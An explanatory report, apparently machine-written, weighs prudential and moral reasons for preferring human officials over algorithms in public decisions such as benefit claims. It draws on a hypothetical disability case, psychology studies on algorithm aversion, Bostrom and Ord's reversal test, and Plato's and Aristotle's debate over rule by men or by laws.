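# Human judgement or government by algorithm: the prudential and moral grounds for preferring people

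## The question, and four ways of deciding one case

Algorithmic governance, or algocracy, is public decision-making organised by computer algorithms that either advise officials or replace them. Governments use such systems to vet benefit claims, choose targets for tax audits and look for fraud. Many people would rather have a human decide, even where a written rule or a computer would be more consistent.

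A preference for government by people over government by algorithm could rest on either of two claims. The first is that people decide better or more safely than machines, in which case the preference should end once machines do better. The second is that people are owed government by other people even when the results are no better. It is hard to tell which claim someone holds, partly because the usual examples change several things at once. It helps to keep the case fixed and vary only who or what decides it.

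### One claim, four deciders

A hypothetical regulation grants disability benefit to anyone who cannot do at least four of ten everyday tasks without help. The tasks include washing, dressing, cooking a meal and walking two hundred metres. A woman who claims the benefit can do all ten, but after any one of them she has to lie down for about five hours, so on a normal day she gets through only three. The people who drafted the regulation asked about each task separately and did not think to ask how many a claimant could do in a day.

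The first way to decide the claim is to give it to an official with wide discretion, who may treat the ten tasks as guidance and depart from them. He asks her what she did yesterday, hears about the rests, and awards the benefit. A colleague might have thought she was malingering and refused, and there would be little in the law to show which of them was wrong.

An official without that latitude must apply the rule as written. She hears the same story, counts no failed tasks, and refuses the claim. She may think the refusal absurd, but she would have refused anybody who gave the same ten answers, and the claimant could have predicted the result at home.

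The next way to decide the case is with a statistical model. The agency has trained it on a few hundred thousand old claims, each with the ten answers, the claimant's age and diagnosis, and whether officials eventually paid. The model estimates a 0.08 chance that officials would have paid a claim with these entries, and the agency pays only when the estimate is above 0.5. The data have no column for lying down. Even if they had one, too few past claimants resembled her for it to change the estimate much.

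The last decision-maker is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. It interviews her by telephone for as long as she likes, asks follow-up questions about the rests, and writes four pages of reasons. The agency has instructed it to serve the regulation's purpose where the wording falls short, and it awards the benefit.

These outcomes are stipulated. A kindly official or a language model can miss the point. Whatever the outcome, the deciders differ in what they can take into account and in whether they are people.

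### Objections to rules and objections to machines

The claimant has the same complaint against the rule-bound official and the scoring model. Both apply criteria that were settled before she made her claim and that leave out the fact that matters. For this complaint, it makes no difference that the official's criteria came from a legislature and the model's from a dataset. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes systems like the scoring model, in which machine learning works out a scheme that reproduces people's past decisions and software then applies it in place of human decision makers.

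She would need a different complaint against the language model, because it did take the rests into account. If she still objects, it may be because no person weighed her case, because nobody can be held responsible, or because the four pages of reasons may have little to do with what produced the award. All of these objections apply to the scoring model too. Since the scoring model is open to both sorts of complaint, it is a poor case for finding out what people really object to.

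| Decider | Are the criteria fixed in advance? | Does a machine decide? | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with wide discretion | No | No | Neither sort, though inconsistency is a worry |
| Official applying a written rule | Yes | No | To rules |
| Statistical model | Yes | Yes | To rules and to machines |
| Language model | No | Yes | To machines |

The result in the last row depends on how the agency sets up the language model. If the agency told it to apply the ten-task list to the letter, the model would decide the claim as the rule-bound official does.

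One real example shows how easily one sort of objection can be mistaken for the other. The same textbook chapter describes an American state that used an automated system to decide who should get a paid caregiver. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor who visited a claimant recorded none because the claimant was an amputee. The mistake didn't depend on a computer, since a person filled in that field and a clerk with a paper form and a points chart would have reached the same silly result. A language model that read the assessor's notes would probably avoid it. We can test any objection to algorithmic governance by checking whether it still applies after each of the same two substitutions. The first replaces the machine with a clerk using a chart, and the second replaces it with a machine that can consider anything the claimant says.

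People treat the two as one mostly because, until recently, they occurred together. The simplest form of automation turns rules that policymakers have already written into software, and the textbook chapter gives benefit eligibility as a typical use. The software makes the rules more rigid, since claimants can offer only the evidence the form has a field for. It can also add rules, because programmers have to pick a meaning where the policy is vague. The chapter warns that they can end up making policy without the authority to do so.

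Software can also turn a human decider into a rule-follower. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes US federal agencies that increasingly require officials to evaluate claims through digital systems, and argues that the design of the tool can matter as much as the text of the rule behind it. An official with wide legal discretion may still have to use a screen with ten boxes and nowhere to type "she has to lie down".

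### Algorithms, bureaucracies and algocracies

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* defines an algorithm as a set of step-by-step instructions for taking given inputs and producing an output. This definition doesn't require a computer, so it also covers recipes and the ten-task regulation, which is one more reason why rules and machines are hard to separate. Danaher therefore limits the discussion to algorithms programmed into a computer, and this report uses "algorithm" in that narrower sense from here on.

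A rule is a general instruction, set before a case arises, that specifies what result follows from listed facts. Discretion is an official's authority to depart from what a rule or tool recommends. Human judgement is a person's decision where no rule fully determines the answer. A human official may exercise almost no judgement, as the rule-bound official in the example shows.

The word "algocracy" comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who was studying office work. *Global Labor* (2009) examines people in India who worked online on projects for American corporations. No manager could supervise the work across continents, and Aneesh argued that software coordinated it instead. A market coordinates people through prices, a bureaucracy through laws and regulations, and an algocracy through program code.

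*Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, the P2P Foundation's excerpts from another Aneesh paper, gives the example of a bank teller who cannot enter an address in the phone number field of a computer form. In a bureaucracy, the teller could break the rule about where to write the address and be reprimanded by a supervisor, but the software makes disobedience impossible. Aneesh concludes that this sort of authority hardly needs people to accept it, since they have no alternative to compare it with. That seems too quick for government, where the people on the other side of the counter can compare, and can sue. The same excerpts quote Max Weber, the sociologist who wrote the classic early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy, conceding that the bureaucratic apparatus hinders the handling of business "in a manner best adapted to the individuality of each case". The disability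 claimant's complaint about rules is therefore at least a century old and was first made about offices run by people.

Danaher adopted the word "algocracy" to describe a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data that officials usually base decisions on, and help to process and communicate those data. The algorithms thereby structure and constrain how people in the system deal with one another, with the data and with the public. Danaher uses the term neutrally, excludes any scenario in which computers seize power for their own ends, and allows that even an ordinary legal bureaucracy can contain an algocratic system. Danaher's main concern is data-mining, which finds patterns in large datasets, so the arguments apply more closely to the scoring model than to a language model that conducts interviews.

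How much the machine decides is separate from what sort of machine it is. The usual terms come from the debate over military drones, and Danaher applies them to government. With a human *in* the loop, the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it, as when an official reads the scoring model's "0.08" and signs the refusal. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, as when a refusal letter goes out overnight but a supervisor can recall it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine sends the letter and nobody oversees it.

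People use these labels loosely. Danaher's example of a human on the loop is a tax system that sorts through data and automatically issues recommendations, warrants and summonses, which human agents then choose whether to act on. By the definition above, that is a human in the loop. The label also doesn't tell us how much the human contributes. Some models rely on factors too complex for anyone to put into words, and the person who has to approve the output may be unable to second-guess it. Danaher goes on to argue from this that opacity threatens the legitimacy of such systems.

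Agencies also mix the arrangements. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), reports that machines at the Kansas Department of Labor now handle "auto-adjudication", while staff concentrate on the cases that need human judgement. This division requires sorting the cases first, and a claimant who truthfully ticks "yes, I can" ten times would look like the easiest kind of case.

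### Legitimacy

The claimant cannot take her claim to a rival government if she dislikes the answer, so it matters whether the decider had any right to give it. Legitimacy is the property that gives a decision-maker the right to exercise coercive power over people. (Social scientists also use the word for mere public acceptance, which a decider can have without that right.) Danaher sorts accounts of legitimacy into three kinds. On an instrumental account, a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it achieves the right aims, such as less crime or more well-being. On a procedural account, it must have virtues that do not depend on the outcome, for example that the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. A mixed account requires both. Danaher prefers the mixed account because a purely instrumental one would let officials treat a witness cruelly if that made the verdict more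 accurate, while a purely procedural one could count a respectful process as legitimate even if it plainly led to bad decisions. He doubts that anybody is a pure instrumentalist, but the position is a useful comparison because someone who held it would rank the four deciders only by their results, regardless of which were human.

### Systems in use

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar scoring model in Britain. People who have applied for Universal Credit, a state benefit, and cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of fraud in these requests before the department pays. The model was trained on past fraudulent claims, according to Counsel's *Good decision making*, and it flags requests that score above a threshold for staff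 to review. DWP began using it in May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor.

A fairness assessment that DWP published in 2025 puts the year's advances to new claimants at 1.4 million, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. The model's savings are small by comparison. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's permanent secretary told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests that human agents then rejected. It is unclear how many of those requests the same agents would have rejected without the model's warning.

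South Africa's government launched a Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 and used an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible. A think tank and a campaign group sued, and the High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, but the Supreme Court of Appeal had yet to hear the case in August 2026, when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley wrote about it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

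Nevada has come closest to the fourth decider, with a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefit. A state employee called a referee still holds the hearing. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool then reviews the evidence, checks the relevant Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which takes effect only if the referee signs it. The state can use the tool without claimants' consent.

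The official account of the tool deserves some caution. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that decision times had already fallen by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the Independent found that the agency was still weeks away from using the tool on live appeals, because disappointing accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, a fault the agency's director said was now fixed.

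The tool may also save less time than it appears to. Officials said it could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, but the referee's review can add another ten to thirty minutes. On a simple appeal, the state may save no time. The contract also sets a 90% accuracy target, and counts a ruling as correct when state workers deem it correct. That is a natural way to check a new tool, but if the tool came to decide better than the workers do, this measure would count the improvement as error.

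## Prudential and moral grounds, and which of them people's resistance rests on

Suppose the disability claimant insists that a human official decide her claim. She has a prudential ground if she thinks an official is more likely to notice the five-hour rests and pay her. Prudential grounds concern better or safer results, so they lapse if a machine does better. She has a moral ground if she thinks another person should decide, even one no more likely to get it right. Moral grounds concern what people are owed in how they are governed and by whom, whatever the results.

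Philosophers often use "prudential" for reasons that concern a person's own good and contrast it with "ethical". *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a paper about bias in ethical judgement, uses the words this way. Here, a prudential reason is one about results, whoever they affect. A minister who automates benefit claims so that fewer disabled people go without money has an ethical reason in Bostrom and Ord's sense, but a prudential one in the sense used here.

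Bad results can also be moral wrongs. If the agency refuses a woman who can't wash and cook on the same day, it withholds money that the benefit exists to provide, and most people would call that unjust. The complaint still counts as prudential here, because a machine that refused fewer such claimants would resolve it. The distinction is between reasons about results and reasons about how and by whom one is governed, and both include serious ones.

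### The equal-performance test

People often give prudential and moral reasons together. One way to separate them is to suppose that the machine decides at least as well as officials on every agreed measure of results, and then ask which objections remain. For disability benefit, this would mean supposing that the language model matches officials on all the agreed measures, which might include how many eligible people the agency pays, how many ineligible people it refuses, how those figures differ between groups, how long claimants wait and how distressed they are afterwards.

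The complaint about the machine's errors then disappears. The machine might still wrongly refuse a claimant whom an official would have paid, but it might also pay one whom an official would have wrongly refused. If there are equally many of each, neither claimant has a better case than the other. The complaint of bias mostly disappears too, since the measures include error rates for each group. Someone may still object to being judged by what happened to people with similar records, however accurate the method, but that is an objection to rules and would apply equally to a clerk using a chart.

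The complaint that algorithms are cold is harder to classify as prudential or moral. A cold interview may upset claimants or lead them to leave out facts that would win their case, and an agency can measure both effects. But a claimant may also feel that her situation ought to matter to whoever decides her case. A warm synthetic voice would not satisfy her on this point if she believes that nothing matters to the program behind it.

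The complaint that "there is no appeal" is mostly about design, because an agency can allow or refuse appeals whether a machine or an official made the decision. If appeals exist and correct as many mistakes as before, all that remains of the complaint is the wish to take the case to a person who has to answer for the outcome.

"A machine should not decide this" sounds like a purely moral objection, and if the speaker means it literally, it still applies when the machine decides well. But many people probably mean that the machine will get the decision wrong, and they would drop the objection if they believed it would get it right.

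If an objection survives the test, that shows what kind of objection it is, but not that it is a good one. It may be strong enough to justify choosing a person over an algorithm when both perform equally well, yet too weak to justify even a few extra wrongful refusals a year.

The test is also limited because it may assume that results can be measured apart from who decides. Suppose that part of the value of the interview is that a fellow citizen acknowledges how the claimant lives. If the agency counts this acknowledgement as a result, no language model can equal an official, and the test cannot begin. If the agency leaves it out, it has already assumed that acknowledgement by a person is not a result. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote the similar difficulty that the value of a state of affairs may depend on how it came about, but they mainly set it aside. The definitions above classify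 such value as a moral ground, but that classification is a choice, and someone could reasonably object to it.

Even ordinary accuracy can depend on who decides. In Nevada, for example, the standard for the appeals tool is state workers' own judgement.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists call the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five experiments on it with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They read facts about real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

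Before the main task, one group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. Another group made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

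The model did better in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they assessed students, and 90–97% larger in a second task, which was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 610 saw the model win, and even those 610 chose it less often than people who had never seen it at work. (In one of the four experiments that made this last comparison, the difference was small enough to be chance.)

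People expected too much of the model, which explains some of this. Participants who had not seen either forecaster perform expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this. Seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

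This resistance seems to rest on a prudential ground, and a mistaken one. Nobody is owed a human forecast of airline traffic, and the bonus rewarded only accuracy. Participants also held other beliefs about results, namely that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and, when the task was about students, at detecting exceptions. The disability claimant would hope that an official could detect exceptions too.

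However, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, so something other than expected accuracy decided their choice. They may have wanted to stay in control. In a later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. That might reconcile an official to a scoring model, but it offers little to the claimant, who would not be making the changes.

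It is also unclear how far aversion to a machine's errors extends to government. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked people to judge descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, the data used, the errors made and whether a person oversaw the algorithm. A mistake reduced the perceived legitimacy of a human decision-maker more than that of an algorithm, roughly the reverse of what the forecasting experiments would suggest. Having a person oversee the algorithm raised perceived legitimacy even where significant errors were likely, and most of all for important decisions such as parole. Participants may have valued the person's involvement for its own sake or assumed that the person would catch the errors.

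### Moral decisions

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) studied decisions about life and liberty rather than forecasts. In one of their nine studies, 240 people from the United States and Canada rated from one to five how permissible it was for a given decision-maker to rule on parole. A human committee received an average rating of 3.42, and a supercomputer called CompNet received 1.80.

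Participants might have expected CompNet to decide badly, so later studies told them the outcome. In one story, a car had hit a child, who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer decided to operate, and the child regained control of his body. Participants still found it less permissible for the computer to have made the decision (rated 2.71) than for the doctor (3.43).

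One good outcome could be luck, though. The final study came closer to the equal-performance test by giving each decider a success rate. When both had a rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer over the doctor. A separate group read that the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, and 72% of them chose the computer.

The first figure shows that most people preferred a human for some reason that success rates don't capture. It doesn't show that they cared much, because choosing the doctor didn't lower the chance of success, so a faint preference or mere familiarity would be enough. The second figure suggests that most people wouldn't give up 20 percentage points of success to have a human. The remaining 28% chose a doctor who would fail five times as often as the computer, so either they had a strong moral objection or they did not believe the numbers.

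The result also depended on how Bigman and Gray asked the question. When participants rated a single decision-maker instead of choosing between two, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to how permissible they found it for that decision-maker to decide. In another study, 64 out of 100 people wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone.

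Bigman and Gray explain the resistance by the fact that machines seem to lack a complete mind. Participants rated machines as less able to think and plan than humans, and as almost incapable of feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in permissibility. The explanation fits either ground. Someone who doubts that a computer can think probably expects it to decide badly, which is a worry about results. But if people object because it can't *feel*, they may believe that only someone capable of caring about the child should decide whether to risk his life. In the story with the successful operation, only the ratings for thinking explained the gap.

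The stories described the computer as a "statistics-based computer system". People who have since spent hours talking to language models might rate a machine's ability to think more highly. They may also have fixed ideas about how machines reason morally. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect artificial advisers to favour whatever produces the most good overall, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way. So some of the aversion may be to a principle that people assume the machine follows, and they might also object to a human official who followed it.

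### What would change people's minds

Recent surveys test more directly whether resistance would lapse if the machines improved. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a 2025 study by Simon Friis and James Riley, whose distinction between performance-based and principle-based resistance is much like the one between prudential and moral grounds. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. They collected 23,570 ratings, or ten occupations per person, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Participants rated each occupation first with AI as it was, and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

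Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. The jobs that stayed off limits included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Public administration seems to include jobs of both kinds, since people found it morally acceptable for AI to replace clerks but had moral objections to it replacing fraud examiners, despite its capability. The survey is an imperfect test of attitudes to government, however, because people asked about automating an occupation may think about the workers who would lose their jobs. A claimant's case for a human decision doesn't depend on the official's need for a salary.

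*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the disability claim. The study assigned 197 people to consider either personal uses of AI or professional ones, which included a system that determines eligibility for government programmes. Participants said whether each system should be developed, why, and what would change their minds. The researchers used a language model, checked against human annotators, to sort the answers into cost-benefit reasoning and reasoning from rules about what is right in itself. Across the ten uses, people who rejected a system reasoned from rules more often than those who accepted it. Some of these rules concerned a need for human empathy or interaction.

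That could mean that people reject these systems on moral principle, or that people who already dislike a system cite a principle when asked to explain themselves. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper based on two studies, supports the second reading. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in this way for three of the four uses studied: AI in law, AI-generated art and AI companions.

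The finding is compatible with the large shift that Friis and Riley measured, because their figures describe the public as a whole, which can shift a lot even if a minority of firm opponents does not. But it is less clear that those opponents hold the moral ground defined here. A single underlying attitude best explained people's views on all four uses. Someone who believes that *government* must be human has no obvious reason to object to a computer-generated painting, so a person who objects equally to both may simply dislike AI. The researchers' summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that news headlines from 2018 to 2024 treated AI as a moral matter at levels comparable to genetically modified food and vaccines, which people oppose for reasons unrelated to who makes decisions.

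Survey wording can also obscure which ground a person's opposition rests on. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It distinguishes this from opposition that depends on results, and notes that studying the latter would require questions that vary the expected performance or the harm to civilians. But a respondent who thinks machines will always be unreliable can also agree with "never". To find out which ground she holds, a researcher would have to convince her that the machine is reliable and then ask again.

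### Full automation and China's Health Code

Studies in democracies tend to find that people want a human involved. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently saw fully autonomous decisions in public administration as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

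*Power in the Loop* (2026), a conference paper, found the opposite in China. It concerns the Health Code, which combined an algorithm's estimate of COVID-19 risk with officials' discretion. Respondents evaluated decisions to quarantine them when they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call a decision reasonable if human officials had been involved than if a big-data model had made it alone. This held after controlling for their trust in local and central government.

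Members of stigmatised groups were especially likely to judge full automation more legitimate. These were ethnic minorities, women and people with a rural *hukou*, the household registration that classes a citizen as rural or urban. Communist Party members tended towards the opposite view. The researchers suggest that the stigmatised groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while Party members were used to benefiting from officials' flexibility.

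The overall result may have a simpler explanation. The respondents were judging a mistake, and a person who looks at a plainly wrong result and confirms it seems to have less excuse than a model does. This would fit Martin and Waldman's finding that people penalise human errors more heavily. But this explanation wouldn't show why minorities and Party members differed, and the researchers' account of that difference seems more likely.

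A villager who expects officials to treat her unfairly has a prudential ground for preferring the machine, which would lapse if officials became fair. But she might also resent having to depend on an official's goodwill at all, even when the official is kind. That would be a moral ground for preferring the machine, since it concerns how she is governed and would remain if the results were equal. Moral grounds do not automatically favour human deciders, and the appeal of a human decision probably depends a good deal on the humans people have had to deal with.

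### Is the preference just a bias?

A sceptic might argue that none of these attitudes deserves much weight. People tend to overrate whatever arrangement they already have, and most have always lived under human officials. They would therefore prefer human officials whether or not they had good reason to, so their having the preference is no evidence that it is justified. This is a debunking argument, which explains a belief without reference to whether it is true.

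The first premise has good support. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a study in which researchers offered two groups of California electricity customers, one with a more reliable supply than the other, the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their own service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

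Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to look for status quo bias. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall, the test is to ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. Anyone who answers yes has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, which would be a coincidence for most quantities. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias.

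In the benefits office, the quantity might be consistency. Suppose that two officials who read the same file agree 70% of the time, and that the language model would raise this to 90%. An opponent says that this would leave too little room for sympathy towards unusual claimants. If she would also oppose a reform that reduced agreement to 50%, she needs a reason to think that 70% is about right. She could point to the risk of a software fault that affects every claim at once, since Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs or the risk of a large loss can justify leaving things alone. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a further way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

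The answer also depends on which quantity one picks. Suppose a machine already decides 30% of claims and the agency wants to raise the share to 60%. An opponent who thinks machines should decide none passes the test easily, because she can say that a cut would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in the same way, since he opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Moderates who like the present mixture find the test hardest to pass.

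Bostrom and Ord's second version of the reversal test also accounts for transition costs and risks. They imagine a poison in the water that lowers everyone's intelligence and a permanent therapy that restores it. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

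In a parallel case at the benefits office, experienced officials retire, and the share of correct decisions is about to fall from 80% to 70%. The agency brings in a language model to help the new staff, which keeps the figure at 80%. Once the staff have gained experience, the agency can either keep the model and reach 90%, or remove it and stay at 80%. If results are all that matter, removing it looks perverse. But someone with a moral ground for preferring people could accept the model as an emergency measure and still want staff to decide by themselves again once they can. She might be wrong, but her position isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water is. Bostrom and Ord apply their tests to judgements about consequences, and acknowledge that the tests cannot fully address objections based on duties.

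A different thought experiment challenges the moral ground more strongly. In it, machines have decided a country's benefit claims for a century, about as well as officials do elsewhere, and a politician proposes replacing them with people. The citizens might be horrified at having a stranger with moods and prejudices rule on their income. If they have never missed having a person decide, the sense of being owed a human decision may be mostly habit. But people can be denied something without missing it, as subjects who had never heard of elections were.

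The usual reply to debunking is that a preference with a psychological cause may still be justified. Smoking is dangerous even if someone believes so only because her mother frightened her with stories about it. Supporters of automation have biases too, including a possible bias towards whatever is new, and exposing them would not show that officials decide better. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, in a guest essay for Michael Inzlicht's newsletter *Speak Now Regret Later*, accepts that moral opposition to AI which ignores consequences could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to treat things as moral issues.

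How much a psychological explanation undermines a preference for human judgement depends on the cause it identifies. If a participant abandons a model because she saw it err, even though she had seen a person make larger errors, that cause gives her no reason to prefer the person. Someone else may prefer an official because she believes a machine cannot understand the claimant's situation. If that belief is true, it is also a reason for her preference, and finding out whether it is true requires examining the machine.

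## How the choice between human self-government and systematic order is framed

Whether a machine understands a claimant's situation depends on the machine, and how much that matters depends on the official who would otherwise decide. Arguments about government by algorithm often don't specify the machine, the official, or both. The Greek philosophers faced a similar problem when they compared human rulers with written law, their systematic alternative. Their answers depended on what sort of ruler they imagined.

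### Men against laws

Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) contains arguments for both sides. Its main speaker, a visitor to Athens, holds that ruling is a science like medicine and that very few people could master it. A city of a thousand, he says, could not produce fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings. Anyone who has the science should rule by it, with or without written laws, because people differ and circumstances change, yet the law gives everyone the same command, "like a stubborn and ignorant man" who takes no questions. He argues that it would be absurd to hold a doctor to the written instructions he left his patients before going abroad if he came home early and found that a change in the weather called for another treatment.

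The visitor then considers rulers who lack the science. He imagines citizens so afraid of crooked doctors that they have an assembly vote on how to treat the sick and write the results on tablets. They choose doctors by lot and prosecute anyone who departs from the text or even does research. This would ruin medicine, but he thinks it would be worse if an ignorant doctor chosen by lot ignored the tablets to make money or please a friend, since the tablets at least record long experience. So Plato ranks the wise ruler first, the law second, and the unwise ruler last. Strict obedience to law is a "second choice" for cities where no natural king has appeared, and none seems to have appeared in any city.

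This ranking does not require the ruler to be human. The visitor says that a doctor who cures us against our will is still a doctor, and he allows the wise to rule unwilling subjects. His argument is therefore prudential, and it would favour a machine that had the science of ruling. Critics of epistocracy, rule by those most likely to decide correctly, deny that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. The visitor's practical reason for having laws is that nobody could sit beside each person for life and say what to do. Language models weaken that reason, because a program that will interview the disability claimant for as long as she likes comes fairly close to doing this.

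Aristotle asks in Book III of the *Politics* whether the best man or the best laws should rule, and he distrusts the comparison of rulers with doctors. A doctor earns his fee by curing the patient and has no reason to depart from good practice out of friendship, whereas officials often act from spite and partiality. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed his doctor would rather be treated according to a medical book. Aristotle describes law as reason without desire and argues that passion distorts the judgement of even the best men. He accepts that people must decide the details no law can settle, but he thinks a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man.

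Aristotle also argues that justice among equals requires everyone to take turns ruling and being ruled, which requires a law to fix the order. This is a moral ground for law that holds regardless of the quality of decisions, and it depends on people governing one another. But he makes an exception for someone so outstanding in virtue that everybody else should obey him permanently, and an advocate of rule by a superior AI could quote that passage.

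A recent argument gives algorithms the role Aristotle gave law. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on AI and political liberty, describes Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithmic government may protect people from arbitrary power better than human rule does, partly because it removes officials' discretion in applying the law. Their view fits the scoring model fairly well, except that the model learned from past officials and may have picked up their partiality. It fits the language model badly, because the agency has given that model wide latitude, much as Plato would give a wise ruler.

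### Four comparisons

Plato's answer changes with the quality of the ruler. When the alternative is a machine, its quality can vary too, which makes four comparisons.

| | Machines as they are | Machines as they might become |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials as they are** | Which should an agency use this year? | Should it plan to hand over later? |
| **Officials at their best** | Would better staffing beat today's tools? | Does anything besides results favour a person? |

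Critics of automation tend to compare officials at their best with machines as they are. In the disability case, they would compare an official who asks the claimant what she did yesterday with a scoring model that doesn't record time spent lying down. The official seems better only because the critics leave out his colleague who would have accused her of faking.

Advocates of government by algorithm tend to compare tired, fallible officials with a system that nobody has built yet, or that its developers have tested only on old files. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024), who think people rely on algorithms too eagerly, observe that optimistic claims about AI often compare it with flawed human decision-making.

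Other people frame the choice without specifying which human or which algorithm they mean. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" aversion in which people prefer human deciders in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Anyone answering a survey about "a human" and "an algorithm" has to imagine both.

A mismatched comparison can still be the right one. A ministry about to sign a twenty-year contract should consider the machines it will have in year ten. If the same money could pay for more officials with better training, the ministry should compare the machines with those officials rather than with its present staff. It is a mistake to assume that one side will improve at no cost while the other stays the same.

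### Are human institutions algorithms too?

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that critics of digital algorithms overlook that government already runs on algorithms. The paper uses the word broadly enough to include recipes, so it also covers the neural networks in officials' brains and the procedures that legislatures, courts and agencies follow. These human algorithms are also complex, hard to inspect and prone to bias. On this view, the critics' complaints apply to people as well as computers, and the choice should depend on which kind of algorithm would work better.

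As far as results go, this conclusion seems right, but it doesn't need the premise about brains, because one can point out that officials are inconsistent without calling them algorithms. The wide definition also creates a problem. If every way of reaching a decision is an algorithm, it no longer makes sense to ask whether a person or an algorithm should decide, and a claimant who thinks she is owed a person's decision is wrong by definition.

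The evidence of human failure in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) is uneven. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that decisions on US social security disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. This bears directly on the disability claimant, whose result may depend on who handles her file. But they also rely on the Bay of Pigs invasion, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the American response to COVID-19, while saying they don't necessarily claim that AI would have prevented these disasters.

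Coglianese and Lai list four preconditions for machine learning: adequate money and expertise, a precisely defined goal, plenty of data on similar events, and data that match the people or events the system will handle. A decision about invading Cuba could hardly have met these criteria, because there is no dataset of invasions of Cuba. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that half of the decisions made within organisations fail, but a failure rate for people means little without the machine's rate on the same decisions.

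Some of their figures for machines are projections. One study they cite suggests that regulators could find up to 600% more water polluters by using machine learning to choose which sites to inspect. This figure compares real inspectors with a hypothetical system, which the agency would still have to buy, maintain and protect against polluters who learn how it selects sites.

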